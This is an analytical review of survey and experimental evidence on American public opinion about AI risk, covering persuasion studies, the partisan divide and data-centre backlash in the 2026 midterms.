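On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard University heard Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counter-arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the hour-long event. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, if developers carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

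Some people would have changed their answers without the talk, as some did in Jenke and King's experiments. At Harvard, 35 of the 89 people changed their answers, 29 of them up and six down. Random changes should go up and down about equally, so the talk almost certainly affected the answers. Whether it changed what people believed is less clear, because after hearing one case for an hour they may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker hoped for. The survey was anonymous, which reduced that pressure but didn't remove it.

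Nearly a third of those who took the first survey did not take the second. If bored or unconvinced people were more likely to skip it, the measured average rise would be too high. The audience was also unusual in that 93% agreed before the talk that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. Soares himself helped measure the effect of his talk.

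A control group would have accounted for ordinary changes in people's answers, but not for the wish to please the speaker. The organisers could have randomly chosen half of the people who wanted to come to attend, surveyed the other half at the same times, and invited them to a later event.

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reported a larger effect from a shorter message. He gave 100 Americans one of four texts on AI risk: a summary of experts' concerns, an explanation of how AI can take its goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story about gradually losing control. Twenty participants were his friends and family, and the other 80 came from Prolific. On average, they spent about three minutes on the whole task. Afterwards, 79% said the reading had made them at least slightly more concerned about catastrophic risks.

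Wilson asked people how a short text had changed their concern about AI risk, and treated their answers as definitive evidence that short texts can influence concern. But he had no comparison group that went without a text, and he did not measure concern beforehand. Three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned", and the other two were "less concerned" and "no change", so someone choosing at random would have reported more concern 60% of the time.

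The story about losing control had the highest average score, but the differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance. With only 25 people per text, Wilson was unlikely to identify the best one.

The change can be much smaller when researchers ask people the same question before and after they see an argument, as in Grace's main survey of 500 people. Among those who saw an argument without counter-arguments, 65% gave the same probability again, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 15.

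The two surveys measured different things, since a text can make people more worried about a danger without making them think it more likely. But a campaign would draw very different conclusions from them about how easily it can change minds. Grace calls her survey "small and scrappy" and says it involved no careful error checking. One of the 11 arguments was a control, and the 1.3-point average excludes it but does not subtract any change it produced.

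She also found that people's answers moved further in both directions when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. In a study that counted only the people who moved up, this imprecision would look like persuasion.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on 8,255 people, but that total combines short interviews and discussion groups with survey experiments. Interviews can show why people misunderstand a message, which is useful for writing a better one. Only the experiments can measure a message's effects, so a large total sample is not enough by itself to establish them.

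### When people also hear the other side

Outside an experiment, people who hear a warning about AI will often hear a reply to it. Grace and Young discovered the effect of such replies by accident, when they listed counter-arguments under each argument in their first round. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction, seven raised it and 12 did not change it. When Grace and Young removed the counter-arguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall.

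A split of 21 to seven would occur by chance only about once in 80 tries. But it comes from 40 people, and Grace compared different rounds of the survey instead of randomly assigning people to see the counter-arguments. The result is only a reason to run a proper experiment. If it were confirmed, it would mean that people's estimates of extinction risk don't withstand counter-arguments, and that a campaign could lose support by starting a debate its opponents are ready for.

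Support for regulation seems to hold up better. In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute made people choose between policies and paired most options with what it considered the strongest objection. It also asked several questions in more than one version, and reported that support for oversight persisted. An objection in a survey question is a much weaker test than a television advert, and an advocacy group may not choose the objection that its opponents would. But the University of Maryland also found that support persisted when people first read fuller arguments against regulation.

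Messages in favour of AI have had mixed results. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* found that a hopeful sentence raised support by one point, and the cheerful article of May 2024 had well under half the effect of the gloomy one. In *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support*, two experiments found that telling people about a scientific consensus raised support for research on socially beneficial AI, but only indirectly. The message made people perceive more agreement among scientists, which was linked to more favourable beliefs and more hope, and these were linked to greater support. Random assignment establishes cause only for the first step, the message's effect on perceived agreement. People who are hopeful about AI might support research into it for other reasons.

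British evidence suggests that hopeful messages can also lose their appeal quickly. In *UK Compass*, a study by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, British adults surveyed by YouGov in December 2025 rated the persuasiveness of five policy messages from 0 to 100 as they heard them. Hopeful messages that named nobody responsible and had no concrete plan scored well at first, but their scores fell sharply when people reflected on them, and they divided supporters of different parties. The most successful messages named a responsible person or organisation, a tangible consequence and a remedy.

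These are still ratings of persuasiveness, with the same limits as a MaxDiff test. But they show that ratings depend on when people are asked, even within one session. They also fit the study's claim that the British public has already made up its mind, since people with a firm view might enjoy an optimistic message and then remember why they disagree. But people with no firm view might react the same way after noticing that the message contained no plan.

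Belgian experiments on government use of AI provide somewhat better evidence of resistance to persuasion. People's existing attitudes to government, privacy and AI influenced their answers more than the information they read. None of these studies fully tests competing arguments about AI risk, which would require giving some people a warning, some a reassurance, some both and some neither.

### Firm views or familiar arguments

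A message may have a small effect for at least two reasons, and they lead to opposite campaign plans. People may have a firm view that the message cannot change, or they may have heard the argument before, so it has already had whatever effect it was going to have on them.

An argument can have a small average effect either because most people have already heard it or because their views are firm. Suppose a warning raises the estimated risk of extinction by 10 points among people who have never heard the argument and has no effect on anyone else. If four-fifths of the public have already heard it, an experiment will show an average rise of 2 points. It will show the same rise if the argument is new to everyone but people are so sure of their views that each moves by only 2 points. In the first case, a campaign should try to reach the remaining fifth or find a new argument. In the second,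 it should probably spend its money on something else.

A control group doesn't remove this difficulty, because its members have read the news too. Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in 2024, more than a year after technology leaders began signing open letters about AI, so they measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already seen many. An earlier American panel survey found that people brought up both social progress and the danger of opening a Pandora's box when discussing AI, and that those who followed more technology news were more likely to mention each.

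The Harvard results fit the idea that familiar arguments have less effect. Estimates rose by 12 points among people who said they had heard a little about AI's existential risk, by 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Among ten self-described experts, estimates fell by 4 points because two of them lowered theirs. All these groups started with similar estimates, so the smaller increases among better-informed people weren't due to higher starting points.

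However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the talk. People Soares had just persuaded may have decided in hindsight that they had known very little, which would create a pattern like this even if earlier knowledge made no difference.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a better method, tested on topics other than AI risk. Its system helps people write a story about their own lives after an imagined event, with AI suggesting the next few words. The researchers tried it on cuts to American science funding, with 1,007 participants, and on cyberattacks against satellites, with 894. One comparison group read a ready-made story on the same topic, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

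They measured how close the risk felt to people's own lives and, separately, which policies people supported. Effects are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely answers vary, so that results on different scales can be compared.

| | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on closeness, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Effect on closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
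| Effect on policy attitudes, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Effect on policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |
| Variation in attitudes explained by ideology | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Written feedback that mentioned earlier views | 13.7% | 6.5% |

The stories made both risks feel equally close, but changed opinions on satellites far more than on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had more settled views on science funding. Their evidence includes the last two rows of the table and the fact that science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years.

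The stories made science funding feel closer, so people did not ignore them, even though their attitudes changed little. A message test on AI that measured only policy support would not detect this kind of effect. If a story about losing control of AI made the danger feel much closer but did not change which policies people preferred, that would be better evidence of a settled view than if the story had no effect at all.

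Something else may explain the gap, because the researchers did not experimentally vary how settled each issue was. For instance, they used two attitude questions for science funding and seven for satellites, and the two sets covered different things. They checked several alternative explanations, such as differences between the samples, and found little support for them.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked about familiarity before people wrote anything, which avoids the problem at Harvard. Among participants who knew little about science funding, the system shifted attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading a story. Among the rest, the effect was close to zero. But people familiar with the topic may have both heard the arguments and settled their opinion, so this result alone cannot show which of the two kept their attitudes from shifting.

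To separate these explanations, researchers would need an argument that even well-informed people have not heard. If it changed those people's minds, they had been open to persuasion but already knew the earlier arguments. If it didn't, their views were probably firm, or the new argument was weak. Researchers had a chance to run such a test for a few days in July 2026, before most people had heard of the Hugging Face hack. By the time the September polls found such widespread worry, most of the public had learned of the hack from the news.

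The evidence for AI is mixed on these indicators. Like science funding, AI has had enormous news coverage, which suggests that opinion should be fairly settled. Yet in 2024 one article considerably shifted support for AI development. The same article barely affected support for regulation, so the two opinions may not be equally firm, even though pollsters often report them together. Chip exports would be a good comparison, since many Americans had no view on them. If a message of similar strength moved opinion on exports much further than opinion on keeping AI under human control, opinion on human control would appear more settled.

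Showing that an effect lasts requires a second interview, and the best of these experiments do not report one. Hoes and Gilardi's participants answered once, Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes straight after the writing task, and the Harvard audience completed both surveys in one evening. The May 2024 changes also come from a single survey. Campaign effects often fade, so a campaign budget should not treat any of these figures as the number of people a message will have persuaded by election day.

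## How far views of AI follow values and party

An opinion may also last because it fits a person's values, such as a commitment to equality, or their party loyalty. Americans' views of AI are related to both, but only weakly on most questions.

### Values and faith in science

For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. They measured four values with four questions each. Individualists want people to look after themselves without help or interference from society. Egalitarians want more equality between groups that differ in race, gender, wealth or power. Risk-averse people avoid small risks even if that means missing larger benefits. Techno-sceptics are uneasy about new technology and cynical about the people who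 develop it.

All four values helped to predict attitudes to AI. When the researchers added them to their statistical model, it explained 20% of the variation in support for government regulation, up from 8%. That is a real improvement, but it leaves four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Part of the improvement is also close to circular, because one of the questions about techno-scepticism asked whether people were worried about where technology is leading, which is partly a question about AI.

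Egalitarians and risk-averse people tend to be wary of new technologies, but in this survey both values predicted more support for AI. The researchers suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. If so, their support depends on that expectation, and an egalitarian who reads in the news that hiring software can be biased might turn against AI without any change in values.

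Older and more conservative respondents saw less benefit in AI and were more hesitant about using it, but they were less keen on government regulation. Their view of regulation presumably reflected their view of government as well as of AI. They were, however, more favourable than others to AI that predicts crime or controls weapons.

The public's support for AI varied little between uses as different as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. When the researchers asked the same questions of 425 master's students who had just taken an AI course, the students' answers varied much more from use to use. Many ordinary respondents may have been applying one general feeling about AI to whatever use the survey described.

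*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a much larger study, also found that people's general feeling about technology was the steadiest predictor of their views on AI. It used World Values Survey interviews with 40,960 people in 24 national samples, including an American one. Among those who took a side on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 57% said good. More than one in ten respondents had never heard of AI.

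People who thought that science and technology make the world better were more likely to approve of AI, and this belief was among the leading predictors in every national sample. Even so, people's other answers did not reliably predict their views of AI. Given one person who called AI good and one who called it bad, a model with 287 pieces of information about each would correctly identify the one who called it good about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the question about science, it would still be right about 75% of the time.

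Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into 11 groups with similar values and social positions, without using their answers about AI. The share who thought AI was good ranged from 49% in one group of religious traditionalists to 62% in one of secular individualists. But three other religious groups were at about 60%, and the most socially liberal secular group was at 54%, so the division was not between religious and secular people. Every group had many people on both sides, and group membership explained only 0.7% of the variation in answers.

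The paper relates this to Converse's argument that most people's political opinions are only loosely connected, and to later work suggesting that opinions become more coherent when parties give consistent cues. The paper is a preprint based on provisional data. Its model excluded party affiliation, so it cannot show how far Americans' views divide by party. The question also did not mention loss of control.

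### The party gap in 2026

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans are in all the recent polls that report results by party. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in the September AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. In October, Reuters found that 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters wanted stricter regulation. In the ABC poll covered by The Pulse of NH, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans called the risk of extinction high.

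The table adds results from four other sources. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* covers its February–March survey, and Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) covers a June survey. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports on the AI Policy Institute's June poll. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports on a poll that Demand Progress published in December 2025.

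| Opinion | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | The Pulse of NH | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| Limit the building of data centres | Reuters | 69% | 43% | 26 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Stricter government regulation | Reuters | 80% | 61% | 19 |
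| Worried about losing own job or hours (employed people) | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| High risk of human extinction | The Pulse of NH | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI is bad for society | The Pulse of NH | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI | The Pulse of NH | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| Government review before release of the most advanced models | Star-Telegram | 76% | 64% | 12 |
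| Technology companies have too much influence on AI policy | Common Dreams | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Fewer jobs over the next 20 years | Pew Research Center | 75% | 68% | 7 |

The two widest gaps are on inequality and data centres, which touch on older party disputes over wealth, energy and the environment. The AP-NORC poll fits this pattern. Similar shares of both parties gave high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. But Democrats cared more about environmental harm and, according to the Los Angeles Times, Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China.

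Some of the 24-point gap on whether the government has done too little may reflect people's views of who is running it. The gap was half that size when the AI Policy Institute asked about a particular rule instead, although the question's wording may also have narrowed the gap.

Even a gap of 20 points leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. If the two parties have equal numbers of supporters, party accounts for this share of the variation in answers:

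gap² ÷ 4*p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the average of the two parties' percentages. For "too fast", the gap is 0.22 and *p* is 0.65, so party accounts for about 5%. For Pew's question about concern and excitement, party accounts for about 0.5%.

Independents are closer to Democrats than to Republicans in their views of AI. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports an April 2026 poll in which 64% of independents had an unfavourable opinion of AI, slightly more than the 61% of Democrats. Among Republicans, 53% had a favourable opinion. Supporting the Democratic Party is clearly not the only reason people dislike AI.

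Many Americans also favour neither party on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. In an earlier Fox News poll, where nearly everyone chose a party, the Democrats led 51% to 46%. The samples and dates differ, but much of that apparent loyalty probably came from the lack of a "neither" option.

Claims that party makes no difference to support for regulation also need care. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation in a 2025 poll, and that party had no significant effect after the researchers adjusted for ideology, age, income and other characteristics. But ideology and party overlap heavily in the United States, so adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties and can hide a division that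 legislators would notice.

### The parties changed places

Pew has asked whether people are more concerned or excited about AI since 2021, long enough to show whether the gap between the parties is growing. The table gives the share in each party who were more concerned than excited, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
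|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | −9 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 |

Since 2021, the gap between the parties has closed and then reopened in the opposite direction, though it is smaller than it was in 2021. Comparing only 2025 with 2026 would miss this reversal and suggest that a united public had begun to divide. Some of the six-point change in the last year could be chance, but the 21-point swing since 2021 is too large to be chance.

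The gap between the parties on jobs reversed even faster. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Two years later the figures were 68% and 75%, so almost all of the change was among Democrats.

Other surveys show the same movement. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Republicans and Democrats held roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but Republicans had since become more favourable and Democrats much less favourable. In Fox News's December 2025 poll, the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen by 7 points in two years, and by 13 points among liberals. Jones found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support around the 2024 election, and warned that AI could become as politicised as climate science.

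These reversals make it hard to argue that partisans had firm opinions of AI rooted in their political principles, because conservative and liberal principles did not reverse between 2021 and 2026. Events may have given Democrats good reasons to worry more, but that wouldn't explain why Republicans, who lived through the same events, became less worried after 2023.

### How leaders divide their supporters

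Party cues could explain the swap. In Zaller's model, attentive people receive the most political messages and judge them partly by which party they come from. So if party leaders take opposing positions on an issue, the gap between their supporters should be widest among the best informed.

For example, suppose half of each party's supporters worry about AI. Party A's leaders then start to warn about it, while Party B's leaders dismiss the danger. Supporters who hear their own leaders and disagree with them have a 50% chance of adopting their view. If 80% of attentive supporters hear the message, worry among them rises to 70% in Party A and falls to 30% in Party B. If only 20% of inattentive supporters hear it, worry among them rises to 55% in Party A and falls to 45% in Party B. The gap between the parties is then 40 points among attentive supporters and 10 points among inattentive ones.

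If both parties' leaders give the same warning instead, people who follow politics become more worried on both sides and no party gap appears. So a gap that widens with political attention suggests that people are following their leaders, while a uniform rise in worry suggests either that leaders agree or that people are reacting to the same events.

In 2026, President Trump gave Republicans a fairly clear cue on AI. He opposed slowing it down, arguing that China would gain an advantage, and called warnings about the technology a "hoax". Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) describes a December 2025 order in which he told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them.

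But other prominent Republicans disagreed. Trump's ally Steve Bannon called for federal action on AI, as did Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist senator who sits with the Democrats. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's effort to override state laws and tried to pass an AI "bill of rights". The Trump administration told Utah Republicans that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

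Democratic leaders were slow to give voters a cue of their own. In December 2025, when Republicans in Congress wanted to block state AI laws, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, avoided taking a position and said the matter had not reached the leadership. By then Democratic voters had already become more worried about AI than they were in 2024, so they can't simply have been copying him.

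The polls partly fit the theory. The share of liberal Democrats more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, while the share among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. The most liberal and most conservative people tend to follow politics more closely, but ideology is an imperfect measure of attention. A better test would compare well-informed and poorly informed supporters of the same party.

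The timing fits less well with the idea that Republicans are following Trump. Republican concern fell by 4 points between 2023 and 2024, before he returned to office, and by only 1 point between June 2025 and June 2026, when his position was becoming clearest. Most Republicans still want stricter regulation, and a third of Republican voters told Reuters that his administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all. Many Republicans are therefore not following Trump on AI, though they may be following another leader.

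Democrats may have been reacting against Trump. Ma and Miles (2025) tested party cues on an imaginary trade agreement and found that people supported it less if their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. Trump's enthusiasm for AI could have a similar effect on Democrats even when their own leaders say little. Jones suggests another possibility, that people expect more benefit from new technology when their party is in power. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 54% of Republicans in a March 2025 survey trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of all adults. If Jones is right, the gap could reverse again under a Democratic president.

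### The missing experiment

An experiment could test these explanations against each other by telling randomly chosen people where the parties stand on AI and then asking what they think. No published experiment appears to have done this, although several have come close.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which had publicly opposed federal limits on state AI laws. They described a candidate with a randomly chosen party and position on AI, then asked whether that position would make people more or less likely to vote for the candidate. This measures how a position on AI changes opinion of a politician, but not how politicians influence opinion of AI, which a party-cue experiment would measure.

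Their results are still evidence against the idea that Republicans accept whatever Trump proposes. Nationally, Trump voters were roughly neutral towards candidates who wanted to limit state regulation, and Trump voters in Michigan and Louisiana strongly opposed such candidates. Supporting legal liability for harm to children helped candidates of either party.

Toscano and Stone also nearly ran the missing experiment. They asked people whether they agreed with statements by public figures, including Josh Hawley, a Republican senator critical of AI, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, but removed the speakers' names to avoid bias. Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man" got 44% agreement, and Sacks's call to cut red tape got 35%. If they had shown the names to a random half of the sample, they could have measured how much each speaker's identity affected agreement.

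*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told some people about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about similar uses by Republicans, and asked whether they supported a moratorium on powerful AI. It did not tell them what either party wanted to do about the technology.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. Briefly warning participants that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. People use party to decide whether to trust an AI system as a source of information. It is unknown whether they would also use it to decide if AI might escape human control.

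### Two readings of the gap

Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, thinks either party could still convince people that it has the right approach to AI. His centre asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", more than on any other issue. The gap between the parties was also smallest on AI regulation, at 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy.

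Among Democrats, 73% said Harris would have done better, compared with 8% of Republicans. That 65-point gap is hard to describe as a lack of polarisation. By the calculation used above, party accounts for about 44% of the variation in those answers, compared with about 5% for the question on the speed of AI. The difference suggests that most people were judging Trump and Harris, so their answers are weak evidence on whether they have a partisan view of AI itself. The 39% who trust neither party are better evidence for Levendusky's argument.

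Others think the division has already begun. Schneier on Security argues that Trump's December order clarified where the political factions stand. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Borwein and colleagues, which found four sets of beliefs about who gains and loses from AI. These beliefs lined up with people's existing political preferences. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to slow or stop job losses, while optimists preferred to help workers retrain. The researchers concluded that politicians could exploit these differences, which implies that politicians had not yet fully done so.

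In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators and studied AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted replied, so the case studies matter more than the survey percentages. Early bills won support from both parties because AI was not yet a partisan issue. Sponsors brought in academics whom both sides trusted, and avoided linking AI to subjects the parties were already fighting over. Agreement became harder as lobbying grew more organised and bills moved from vague principles to stronger rules.

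New events can also bring the parties closer. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that support for regulation rose significantly between 2022 and 2023, and that a majority of Republican local policymakers had come to favour it. They remained less supportive than Democrats, but there was some sign that the gap was shrinking.

On balance, worry about AI has started to divide along party lines, but majorities in both parties still want regulation. It is unclear whether the Republican majority is shrinking, because pollsters have rarely published results by party for the same regulation question over several years. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* comes closest. In March 2025, majorities in every party group preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. In April 2026, more Republicans supported regulation than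 opposed it, even if it meant losing the lead to China. But the two surveys described different downsides, so they can't establish a trend.

Republican support for regulation may also depend on the form it takes. A Republican who wants stricter rules might accept legal liability for AI companies but oppose a new federal agency. If pollsters asked only about stricter rules, they would count that person as a supporter of both.

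## What voters and campaigners did in 2026

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, and voters in 13 states approved 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres. Truthout, citing NBC News, reported in *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) that 56% of voters in the main survey called data centres and AI a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres had contributed to Democratic victories.

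The fifth test of a formed opinion is whether it affects behaviour. Americans' views of AI would pass if people voted based on them, but the 56% is still only a poll result, and most of the action people took in 2026 was about buildings.

### One survey with several names

NBC, CNN, CBS and the Associated Press all reported results from the same survey, which the research firm SSRS (2026) ran for seven news organisations. Each organisation publishes the results under its own name, so the same finding from CNN and CBS counts as one piece of evidence. The organisations also share a questionnaire, which they prepared together for the previous year's edition (SSRS, 2025).

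According to the Associated Press' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*, SSRS planned about 75,000 interviews across all 50 states between 22 October and election day, plus about 25,000 at polling places in 15 states. It invited a random sample from official lists of registered voters and added people from its own random-sample panel. It also used a panel from Verasight, some of whose members join through internet advertising, and adjusted the combined sample to keep these members from distorting the results. If people had not yet voted when they took the survey, SSRS contacted them again on election day to check what they did.

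Even if only 10,000 people answered the question about AI, the sampling error would be about one percentage point, or somewhat more after the adjustments. The wording of the questions affects the results much more.

### How important AI was to voters

The survey measured importance in two ways. Voters chose the country's top issue from a list of six: the economy, the state of democracy, crime, foreign policy, health care and immigration. AI was not on the list. Voters also rated separate factors in their decision, and could call as many crucial as they liked.

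Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* gives CNN's final figures for people who voted for a Democratic House candidate. Of these, 62% called government corruption crucial and 59% called the cost of living crucial, but fewer than 3 in 10 said this of AI data centres. Among all voters, more than half called corruption crucial, slightly more than for the cost of living, according to Associated Press' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). The share who called data centres crucial was probably lower among all voters than among Democratic voters, because Republicans objected less to them. Much of the 56% for AI and data centres must therefore have come from people who called them a major factor but not a crucial one.

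Reuters and Ipsos ran a separate poll of 1,765 adults in the five days before the election. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports its results for registered voters.

| Opinion | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and AI were a crucial or major factor | Truthout, all voters | 56% |
| Corruption was crucial | Scripps News, Democratic House voters | 62% |
| Cost of living was crucial | Same | 59% |
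| Immigration enforcement was crucial | Same | 28% |
| AI data centres were crucial | Same | Under 30% |
| Limiting data centres is very important or the most important issue | *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* | 42% |
| Cost of living is the top issue in deciding how to vote | Same | 48% |
| AI is one of the two top issues | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% |

As with extinction risk, the share depends on how strict the question is. Voters can call many issues very important but can choose only one as their top issue. In the Reuters poll, 48% chose the cost of living, 26% chose democratic norms and 13% chose immigration. That leaves at most 13% for all other issues, including AI, although 42% of the same voters had called limits on data centres at least very important. Living costs also ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health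 Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

### Fear of AI or objections to a building

Reports of the survey describe the AI question differently. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) and the CNN analysis both refer to "AI data centers", while Truthout refers to data centres and AI. If the question was only about AI data centres, it did not cover AI policy in general. If it named both, people could have answered yes because of either one. Either way, we cannot use the 56% figure to distinguish fear of advanced AI from anger about electricity bills or the use of farmland.

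The survey's other questions show that many voters who opposed a local data centre also expected AI to do harm, but not all did. CBS News reports that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that these voters tended to oppose a data centre in their community. Voters who expected AI to help society were more open to having one. Among Democratic House voters, 88% opposed a local data centre but 65% thought AI would mostly hurt society, so at least 23% opposed the data centre without expecting AI to be mostly harmful.

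Some of Trump's strongest supporters also oppose having a data centre nearby without favouring a pause in AI development. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which 55% of people who identify with his MAGA movement wanted companies to continue developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% favoured a pause. Yet 40% of them opposed a data centre within ten miles of their home, and 29% supported one. At least 13% therefore opposed a nearby data centre but did not favour a pause.

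Opponents' own words are better evidence of their reasons. In August 2026, survey researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 adults about data centres, and 65% opposed building them in their community. The researchers describe the answers in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Environmental damage came up most often (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), broad distrust of AI and its industry (13%), and utility costs (10%).

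The article does not make clear whether these are percentages of everyone interviewed or only of the opponents. The share of opponents who mentioned distrust of AI could be up to a fifth in the first case and is 13% in the second, so most opponents did not give AI itself as a reason. One person who did wanted AI to be "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to what safety campaigners say. Someone else complained about noise and the look of the buildings.

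Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centres goes beyond local nuisances. About two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres anywhere in the United States, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), which covers the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. People wouldn't hear the noise from a data centre in another state. Still, they might object to it because of its effect on electricity prices or water, or out of sympathy with the neighbours, without worrying about what the computers are used for.

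### Why a major factor may not change a vote

An issue changes someone's vote only if that person would otherwise have voted differently. A loyal Ohio Democrat who hates the data centre near her house can truthfully call it a major factor in her vote, but she would have voted Democratic anyway. An Ohio Republican may hate the data centre just as much and still vote Republican because he cares more about immigration.

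Many people in the survey are like the second voter. Sunnucks reports in *Blue blowout* that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community and that 64% of those opponents were Democrats. "Democrats" here almost certainly means people who voted for the party. The group makes up nearly half of all voters, and only about 6 in 10 of the party's House voters identified as Democrats, which is too few to reach that share. If so, the other 36% of opponents, about 27% of all voters, did not vote Democratic.

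By the same calculation, about 20% of all voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor but did not vote Democratic, since Democratic voters made up 65% of those who gave that answer. Some of them may have found a Republican who shared their view, because many Republican candidates had moved away from unrestricted construction by election day, and others were presumably like the Ohio Republican.

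People who voted Democratic had plenty of other reasons to do so. Almost all of them, 98%, disapproved of Trump's presidency. In the Reuters poll, 48% of people who had voted or planned to vote thought of their ballot as a vote against him. An issue could have mattered to many of these voters and still changed very few votes.

In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition still predicted a Democratic vote after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. They suggested that Republicans' connections with an unpopular industry may have contributed to their losses.

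That adjustment rules out the simplest objection, that Democrats just happen to dislike data centres. But the article does not list approval of Trump among the things the researchers adjusted for. Trump promoted data centres loudly, and said that Americans who want to live in "squalor" should not have one, so a person who became angry with him over inflation might have turned against data centres and his party at the same time. Interviewing the same people early in the year and again after the election would show which change came first.

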